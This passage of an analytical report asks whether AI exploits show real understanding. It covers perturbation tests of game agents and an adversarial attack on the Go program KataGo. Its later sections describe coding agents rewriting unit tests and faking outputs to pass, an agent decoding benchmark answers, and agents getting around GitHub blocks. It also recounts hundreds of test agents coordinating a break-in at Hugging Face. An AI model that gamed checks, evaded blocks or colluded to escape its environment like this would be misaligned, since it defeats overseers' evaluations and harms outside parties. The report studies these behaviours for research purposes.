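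Many critics worry that phrases such as "the AI thinks" make the public overrate AI. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, using short descriptions of 16 imaginary products, including a language tutor and a delivery vehicle. Each participant compared pairs of similar products, one described in human-like terms and the other not, with the wording assigned at random. Participants answered some questions about which product they would trust for themselves and others about which would give its users better output.

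Of the two questions, the one about output is closer to perceived ability. On that question, people chose the product with the human-like description 50.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. On personal trust, the figure was 51 percent. In the first of two studies, words that implied thinking, such as "know" or "decide", seemed to help. The researchers then used those words for different products, and the advantage almost disappeared. The recommendation products and personal assistants that had benefited from those words still did somewhat better with other human-like wording, so the type of product probably mattered more than the verbs.

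Anthropomorphic wording also made little difference in a longer text. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed a final sample of 815 people in the United States before and after they read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

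The survey included questions about ability, such as whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment within 10 to 20 years. It also covered loss of control, safety testing and responsibility for harm. The choice of wording had little or no effect on people's views. Another packet, which warned of catastrophic dangers from AI, did change their views, so the survey could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues caution that a small effect could still build up over years of reading such language.

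Presentation can affect people's judgments when it changes more than the verbs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models. The videos described what a language model is, whereas Inie and Hou changed only the wording. The video study mainly measured perceived mental capacity, which people may judge separately from skill.

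These results seem to conflict with the Morgan experiment, in which a human-like presentation changed what people did. But Morgan had a name and a logo as well as active verbs, and the studies measured different things. Inie and Hou measured people's overall opinion of a system. Dreyfuss and Raux also measured how closely people's expectations for easy problems followed their expectations for hard ones, and found a stronger link for Morgan than for the black box. Human-like presentation may therefore have little effect on a person's general opinion of AI but still affect what they conclude from a particular success. The second effect would matter more for exploits, but only one small experiment supports it.

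### Does knowing more help?

Relevant knowledge did little to protect people from misjudging AI in these studies. In the lunar lander experiment, students who landed more ships themselves were more confident about their predictions but no more accurate. In Inie's study, people's preferences for human-like descriptions didn't vary with how much they said they knew about computers. In the Reddit experiment, people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge seemed to respond more strongly to the display of three functions, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. They may simply have paid more attention to what the assistant could do, which would be sensible.

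None of these experiments recruited AI researchers, so they compare better-informed and worse-informed members of the public. Researchers know things that could correct a projection, such as how a system was trained and where similar systems fail. But in their literature review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that experts also describe AI systems in terms of intentions, and can thereby assume the understanding that is in dispute. They suggest that fluent language gives people the impression of a mind, much as a pattern in the clouds gives the impression of a face, and that knowing the speaker is a program may not be enough to remove it.

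Specialists also disagree about whether the impression is mistaken. The review discusses the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who point out that the sense of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but persists with current language models. They treat this as a real difference between the systems. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance could strengthen the same illusion. More conversation won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the model to keep sounding convincing.

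## Experiments on the machines: does the behaviour survive a change?

Perturbation tests are useful because a habit and an insight can look identical until conditions change. Pfungst ran one when he fitted Clever Hans with blinders. Such tests are easier to run on programs, because researchers can change a program's entire environment and repeat the test a thousand times.

### The tunnel in Breakout

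In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when hit. In 2015 DeepMind described an agent that had learned to open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounced between the ceiling and the top of the wall and cleared many bricks quickly. Tunnelling is a legitimate way to play, not an exploit, but observers drew the same kind of conclusion from it. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, remark that perhaps no other high-level strategy of a trained agent has been written about so much.

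The strategic interpretation is that the agent recognises a half-finished tunnel and aims at it. A simpler explanation also fits the behaviour. An agent that tends to return the ball to the same part of the wall will make a hole there whether or not it aims at holes. Once the ball gets through, the agent scores many points quickly, which reinforces the habit.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested how well Breakout skills survive small changes. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, A3C, on ordinary Breakout and then had it play four altered versions without further training:

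- the paddle sat a few pixels higher;
- a wall in the middle of the screen blocked part of the route to the bricks;
- a single group of bricks vanished when hit and reappeared somewhere else;
- there were no bricks, only three balls to keep in play.

The ball moved as before, and points came from the same sources. For comparison, the researchers used their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect and plans by working backwards from a reward. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of an image, so they gave a second version of A3C information about the objects too.

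| Average score | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.33 on standard Breakout, so the raised paddle and the extra wall hardly affected it. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so we can't tell how far it fell to reach its low scores on the changed versions. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, which is very little for an Atari agent.

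Another experiment in the same paper doesn't need the missing baseline. During training, bricks were placed at random, and hitting one added a point if it was one of six colours and subtracted a point if it was one of two others. For the test, the researchers put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned which colours add points should aim for the good side, while one that only keeps the ball in play should hit both sides and finish near zero. A3C averaged −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with the object information, against 5.77 for the Schema Network. Scores varied a lot from game to game, but this is better evidence than the table, because the two explanations predict different scores even for a mediocre player.

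Tosch and colleagues tested whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. They rebuilt the game so that they could place every brick, and used an agent trained for 50 million steps. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to make that hit. An agent that aims at tunnels should be about as quick on the left as on the right. This one sent the ball to predictable places whatever the layout. It cleared a column in the centre very quickly, the column to the left of that and some bricks at the upper left more slowly, and took about equally long over all the rest.

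The same agent did well when the researchers launched the ball at 72 different angles, including many it may never have seen in training, though it sometimes got stuck bouncing the ball straight up and down without making progress. So it had learned something fairly general about returning the ball, but apparently nothing general about tunnels. Its failure shows that an agent can play Breakout competently without aiming at tunnels. It can't prove that DeepMind's 2015 agent didn't aim at them, because this was a single agent trained with a newer algorithm.

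Other researchers had looked for the strategy inside the network using saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of the screen most affect the network's output. In some Breakout frames the map lights up around the tunnel, as though the agent had noticed it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright patch should follow the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways, the patch grew fainter if the tunnel moved left and stronger if it moved right. When they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, the patch was not mirrored either. Its brightness evidently depended on the tunnel's position.

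Atrey and colleagues measured the heat map rather than where the agent sent the ball, so their result weakens one argument that the agent aims but doesn't test whether it does. Two of those colleagues, Clary and Jensen, also worked on the Toybox study, so the two results are less independent than they look. Atrey and colleagues also surveyed the field, and what they found is perhaps more worrying than the Breakout result. In 11 papers that used saliency maps, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, 40 of which explained what an agent had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

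### How to run a test

These studies suggest a procedure that would work equally well for an exploit:

1. **State the rival explanations so that either could turn out false.** Atrey and colleagues recommend naming what the agent responds to, what it has learned about that thing and what it will do as a result. "The agent aims at unfinished tunnels" passes. One claim in their survey, that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, does not, because it is unclear what observation would contradict it.
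2. **Find a change on which the explanations predict different behaviour.** *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of language models and physics questions, describes two useful kinds: small edits that should change the right answer, and edits that should leave it alone. A system that ignores everything passes the second kind and fails the first.
3. **Check what the change really did.** Moving the player across the board to test its reaction to an enemy also changes its route, so a drop in score could have either cause. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) deals with a related problem by measuring how severe each change turned out to be, instead of relying on how severe the experimenters meant it to be.
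4. **Run controls.** A random player shows what score comes free. An agent trained on the changed version shows what score is possible, and human players show whether the change made the task harder for people.
5. **Measure the drop over many games, with learning switched off.** Otherwise the agent may simply search again.
6. **Inspect the internals where possible, and test what turns up.** In the maze game Amidar, Atrey and colleagues found that the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own figure. When they replaced the displayed score with random numbers, the agent did worse, but the map barely changed. The map alone would not have revealed the difference.

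In an invented example, an agent in a warehouse game earns a point whenever a parcel passes a scanner. The designers wanted it to scan a shelf of parcels, but it passes the same parcel across the scanner every three seconds, which is how long the scanner takes to reset. A light turns green when the scanner is ready, and scanning early restarts the wait. In a five-minute game, the agent scores 96 points out of a possible 100.

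It may have learned to wait for the green light, or it may have learned only a three-second rhythm. Either would give 96 points. If the experimenters lengthen the reset to five seconds, the highest possible score falls to 60. An agent that uses the light should come close to that, while one with only a rhythm will scan too early every time. They also try moving the scanner, and repainting the walls, which shouldn't matter. They then calculate

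share of skill kept = (agent − random player) / (agent trained on the changed game − random player)

| Change | Random player | Agent | Agent trained on the changed game | Share of skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 96 | 96 | 100% |
| Walls repainted | 4 | 92 | 96 | 96% |
| Scanner moved | 4 | 73 | 96 | 75% |
| Reset takes five seconds | 2 | 5 | 58 | 5% |

The agent can usually find the scanner in a new place, but it times its actions by a rhythm instead of by the light. The score of 58 in the last row shows that the game was still playable with the slower scanner. The table doesn't explain why the agent ignored the light. The agent may never have needed the light, because the rhythm worked, or the light may be too small for the network to detect. The experimenters could train another agent with a bigger light, or check whether anything in the network responds to the light's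 colour.

If the agent had scored 58 itself, they could say it had a working model of the reset, but not that it could do anything else.

### Making the game easier

A trained agent's score may drop simply because the change made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier. They stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

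In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Heat maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to be paying proper attention to the game. But when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse. In one version, the opponent stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who is watching the ball.

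Blüml and colleagues tested agents on one variation of each of 15 games. They also recruited around 130 people, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People improved on 13 of the games. Among the agents that learn directly from the screen, IMPALA coped best, yet it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), showed that agents trained on such altered games learned to master them, so the changes had not made the games unlearnable.

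People did worse on the other two games, and markedly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had memorised a safe route through the old maze, which is the same sort of shortcut that the researchers criticise in agents. The players also had 15 minutes to adjust to the new version, while the agents' learning was switched off. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair, though crossing a road full of parked cars should not require 15 minutes of practice.

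The paper's title overstates its results. A footnote limits "intelligence" to adapting to simplifications of this kind. Across a larger set of variations, IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players, so an agent can rely on shortcuts and still be skilled.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

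The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. It learned to beat KataGo but learned very little about Go, and amateurs beat it easily.

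One game against an amateur is enough to show that the adversary is a weak player, though someone who knew only that it had beaten a superhuman program would naturally think it was even stronger than that program. KataGo, the program it beat, also has a weakness that no strong human player has, which is that it misjudges rings of stones. But it handles almost all other unfamiliar positions better than professionals do, so its model of the game is still very good.

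A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then copied the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a KataGo program on a public server, won after giving it a nine-stone head start, and beat a different program, Leela Zero. The adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another program, ELF OpenGo. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversary still planned as if it were playing KataGo. Still, the results are consistent with the expert having understood why the attack works and the adversary having mostly learned how to carry it out against one opponent.

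The researchers also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. Training KataGo against the attack changed those same channels, so they are probably related to the mistake.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, taking none of 50 games against one of the newer networks. After more training of its own, it won 47 percent of games against that network at the setting of about 4,000 positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly, each time training new attackers against the defended program. With the program examining about 65,000 positions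 per move, the results were:

- Against a May 2024 version of KataGo, with much more training on ring positions, a new attacker won 56 percent of games.
- Against a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, the last attacker won 42 percent.
- Against a program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, an attacker won 78 percent. This makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network was to blame.

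The defences stopped known attacks almost completely and made new ones take more computation to find. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096.

Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, though the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. A beginner who has learned to watch for rings can defend against all of them, but the trained networks seem to have learned each variety more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs that learn only by playing themselves rarely face positions from which they could learn the general rule, but did not test this.

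### Phantom crafting

An exploit can also stop a system from learning the skill it appears to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned Minecraft from online videos of people playing and was then trained further by reinforcement learning. Players gather wood, turn it into a crafting table and use the table to make tools, starting with a wooden pickaxe. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds and 970 consecutive actions to make the table, so a program that acts at random will almost never manage it.

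Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found a quicker way to the reward. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player has not made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table to work at, so it could not make a pickaxe.

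Anyone who looked only at the reward for crafting tables would have credited the agent with a skill it lacked. The next task, making a pickaxe, revealed this because it requires a working table. Designers can build such checks into an environment by making later rewards depend on earlier products being real.

A second version of the agent, which had extra training on the first few minutes of human play, when people make tables and simple tools, did not get stuck on the glitch. The researchers hypothesise that it already knew the proper method well enough to reach the larger rewards that depend on real tools, and that once an agent reaches those rewards regularly, the glitch is no longer worth using. The obvious experiment would be to stop counting phantom items and see whether the first agent then learned to make a pickaxe. Even if the researchers are right, reward alone would explain why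 the second agent gave up the glitch.

### Planning with meaningless names

Most of these agents are historical, and each could play only the game it had trained on. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, which can attempt almost any task someone can write down. When a language model does well, the usual alternative to general intelligence as an explanation is that its training text contained something similar to the task.

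*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning problems of eight types, such as delivering packages by truck or stacking blocks in a given order. Each problem came with a formal description of the possible actions, and a program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings and kept the logic the same. A model should fail the renamed problems if it relied on familiar words rather than the rules. Conventional planning programs ignore names, so the change doesn't affect them.

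| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 lost everything, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 percent. An observer who had concluded from older models that language models only match patterns would have been badly wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

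Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model often recognised a puzzle despite the random names. It identified the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, from its structure alone. Memory of similar puzzles might therefore have helped with the four types of problem that it identified, where the number solved fell from 104 with ordinary names to 97 with random ones. But recognition can't explain much of the performance it kept, because it never identified the other four types and still solved 134 of those problems with random names, against 141 with ordinary ones.

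On easier problems, the effect of disguised names has almost disappeared. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working without help, solved an average of 97 percent of the problems across four sets, including some with disguised names.

### Failing and passing for the wrong reasons

A model can fail a test because it can't see the problem properly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The models received the same puzzles either as text, with a number for each colour, or as pictures. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent as text and 6 percent as pictures. People, who saw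 pictures, solved 73 percent.

The model may have understood some of the puzzles despite its fall from 77 to 6 percent. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words, and a good share of the rules that models gave for the pictures were the intended ones. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they got the answer wrong even when they had the right rule. When o3 could write and run code to analyse the images, its score rose to 29 percent.

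In this experiment, accuracy alone made the models look worse than they were on pictures but better than they were on text. In one text puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the values that occurred least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. The colours were numbered arbitrarily, so renumbering them could break that rule without affecting the intended one. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns that researchers can both overestimate and underestimate machines when they give them tests designed for people, and recommends borrowing methods from those who study animals.

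Passing a changed test can also mislead, if the change leaves another clue in place. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from a standard test in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. Models that answered directly kept between 36 and 72 percent of their performance, although the sentences had lost much of their meaning. The three most robust models held up best on items that they could solve from the second sentence alone. Deleting function words instead, such as "the" and "of", reversed that advantage, so the models' resilience had depended on which clues were left.

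Even a clean pass is little evidence of ability at other tasks. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a very small language model that can only solve chess puzzles. On beginners' puzzles it beat larger language models whose developers had credited them with some understanding of chess, so a high score on such puzzles doesn't require any wider ability. The Schema Network could still use its model of Breakout after Kansky and colleagues moved the paddle or added a wall, so it understood the game by this report's definition, but they tested it on nothing else.

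## Language-model agents, where an exploit can show understanding

The boat in CoastRunners needed a long training run to find its exploit in the lagoon, and nothing it received could have indicated that people wanted a race. A language-model agent, by contrast, gets its task in words. It is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and search the web. It can sometimes find an exploit the first time it is given a task, describe how the exploit works and say that the user would object. Random variation and selection explain this behavior much less well than they explain an evolved gait.

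Training these agents still involves a search. Dharna and colleagues describe how developers train the models on vast amounts of internet data and then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as mathematics and coding. But most of that training concerned other problems, so on a new task the agent uses something it already learned, either a trick or a way of working out how the new task's checks operate. Even an observer who can tell which one it used would still need to ask whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, and whether it has goals that last beyond the task.

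### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In one example, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. The researchers told agents to prioritise the description over the tests and to leave the tests unchanged. Any pass is therefore an exploit, and researchers can count it without guessing at the agent's purpose.

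OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set built from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but only 2.9 percent in the matching set from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some of the methods were crude, such as rewriting the test or adding a line that returns the wrong answer for the number 7. Others were more ingenious. If two tests require the same calculation to give both 4 and 5, an agent can return an object built to count as equal to anything. It can also count how often the tests have called its function and change the answer accordingly.

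The agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Allowing only one submission lowered the average cheating rate on one set from 38 to 33 percent, so most of the cheating did not depend on repeated feedback. An agent may still experiment before it submits, but it doesn't get the millions of attempts that made the evolved exploits unsurprising.

Memory is the main alternative to understanding as an explanation for these exploits. Human programmers sometimes tailor code to a test, and training may have rewarded models for doing the same on other problems. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their cheating on one set of tasks. A single habit could produce that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 varied more, using each of four methods more than 14 percent of the time.

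Zhong and colleagues also ran something close to a perturbation test. They undid any edits to the tests before scoring, so that rewriting them no longer worked. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on such edits, but it did not stop agents from using the other methods. An agent that knows what a test compares can look for another way to satisfy it, while one with a single trick cannot. (Opus 4.1 may have known other tricks and not used them. The experiment recorded what agents did, which is not always the limit of what they can do.)

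Later agents changed course more clearly. Rogero (2026) collects several cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, then tried to find and decode the answers. Anthropic documented two runs in which this succeeded and sixteen in which it failed. The failures matter, as they did for Q*bert, but they look different from the Q*bert network's because each step of the plan makes sense only in light of the one before, whether or not the plan worked.

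These cases are good evidence of competence, at least at dealing with automated checks. The frequency of exploits is a poorer guide, because a model can refrain from an exploit that it is able to find. Rogero reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw Opus 4.6 attempt to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. He also reports that the software company Cursor judged in an audit that a later Claude model had retrieved a known solution, instead of deriving one, in 63 percent of its successful repairs. But findings are mixed on whether more capable models exploit more. In *ImpossibleBench* they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models reward hacked less.

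### Does the agent know it is breaking a rule?

In June 2025 METR published an experiment on whether asking models not to cheat would stop them. Rogero reprints the results for five versions of a prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
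| A claim that the code will help Alzheimer's researchers, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The rates stayed high whatever the prompt said. The model may have defied the instructions, or it may have failed to connect "cheat" with what it was doing.

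The models' written reasoning helps separate these possibilities. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that were still in training, one of which planned to make a checking function worthless so that it would always report success. In a 2026 benchmark he cites, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A written plan is evidence that the exploit was deliberate, but weaker evidence that the model regarded it as forbidden. Even the word "hack", which appears in some of the quotations, is ambiguous because programmers also use it for a quick fix.

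Researchers also disagree about how far to trust a chain of thought. In one experiment, models that had changed their answer because of a hint mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 percent of the time. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) found, however, that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed the clue. A complicated exploit is therefore more likely to leave a trace than a simple one, although the trace is more reliable evidence of how the agent reached the exploit than of why it did so.

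Researchers can change the rule and watch the behaviour instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. Zhong and colleagues did this by varying how strictly the prompt dealt with faulty tests. The strictest version included an instruction to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. In a separate experiment, agents could also end the task by submitting a request for a human.

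| Cheating rate on contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, looser prompt | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, with the option to ask for a human | 9% | 12% |

On the short problems, the choice of prompt did not significantly affect how well the models did on the unaltered tasks, so the strict wording hadn't simply made them worse programmers. GPT-5 could evidently tell which solutions the strict wording ruled out, because it almost never produced them when given that prompt. But the table also makes the high rates under looser prompts harder to condemn. An agent that cheats 92 percent of the time when the instructions leave some doubt, and 1 percent when they don't, may have thought the user really wanted it to pass the tests.

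The 54 percent on software repairs is harder to excuse, since those agents had strict instructions too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

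Each agent's task was to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's makers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, many of them while looking for a way around an impossible task. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

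The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well, an idea they took from the benchmark's published description. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist, when they could have submitted their answers and passed. Reward for beating the check can't explain this, because this test had none, but a mistaken belief about the scorer easily can. Although the agents were wrong, their mistake is evidence of understanding, because they needed a model of their situation to make it.

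The agents' coordination also suggests understanding. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that the rest could learn from the outcome. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The group also had conflicts and duplicated work, and by the end of the period investigated it had not found the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for.

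According to the report, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort and because they tended to help their peers. A reader's comment on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, points out one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. That would partly excuse them for joining, but they would still have recognised beforehand that the attack was unethical.

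One weakness of these findings is that the investigators delegated most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That would be the same error that observers of exploits make. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, terms that another LessWrong reader called extremely restrictive. The estimates of how many agents took part rest largely on recorded messages, so they deserve more confidence than the accounts of what the agents were thinking.

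Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape" their test environments. This is a fair statement about security, but "escape" suggests that the agents were seeking freedom, while the investigators describe them as trying to pass a test.

### Unfamiliar games as evidence of breadth

The break-in took a lot of skill, but it was in a field where developers train and test models heavily. We need separate evidence to tell whether the same models can cope with something new, and the best evidence comes from games nobody had played before.

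The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small turn-based games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so repeating a routine that worked once is not enough. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed, which penalises blind trial and error. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never beat a level beyond the introductory one. By contrast, an observer of an evolved exploit usually doesn't know how many attempts were made or what chance would have achieved.

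People could solve every game. In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for the first of those models and 0.18 percent for the second. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
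| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard-setup score for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and in the same month it scored 7.8 percent on games that ordinary people finish in minutes. Anyone who inferred from the attack that Sol could quickly master any unfamiliar environment would have been badly wrong. The test may have understated Sol's ability, since OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a large part of the poor result to the setup. But tripling Sol's score would still bring it to only about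 23 percent.

The two columns differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to judging the model by the 99.9 percent alone, and comparing that figure with Sol's 7.8 is certainly wrong. But the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move.

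With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The model kept notes, in a shorthand it had made up, on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that compared its predictions with what then happened. The notes and the program come close to showing directly the kind of model of a game that a perturbation test is meant to detect. ARC Prize saw no sign that GPT-6 Astra tried to break out of the test environment during those runs.

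ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, found the model impressive but wrote that nobody yet knows how robustly it can build such models. He expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks. These limits are reasonable, but the claim is still much stronger than any that an exploit could support. GPT-6 Astra learned many unfamiliar games from scratch, while none of the narrow systems in the older case reports could have attempted a second game.

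### Apes, shutdown and the case against mental language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, repeats a mistake made by researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

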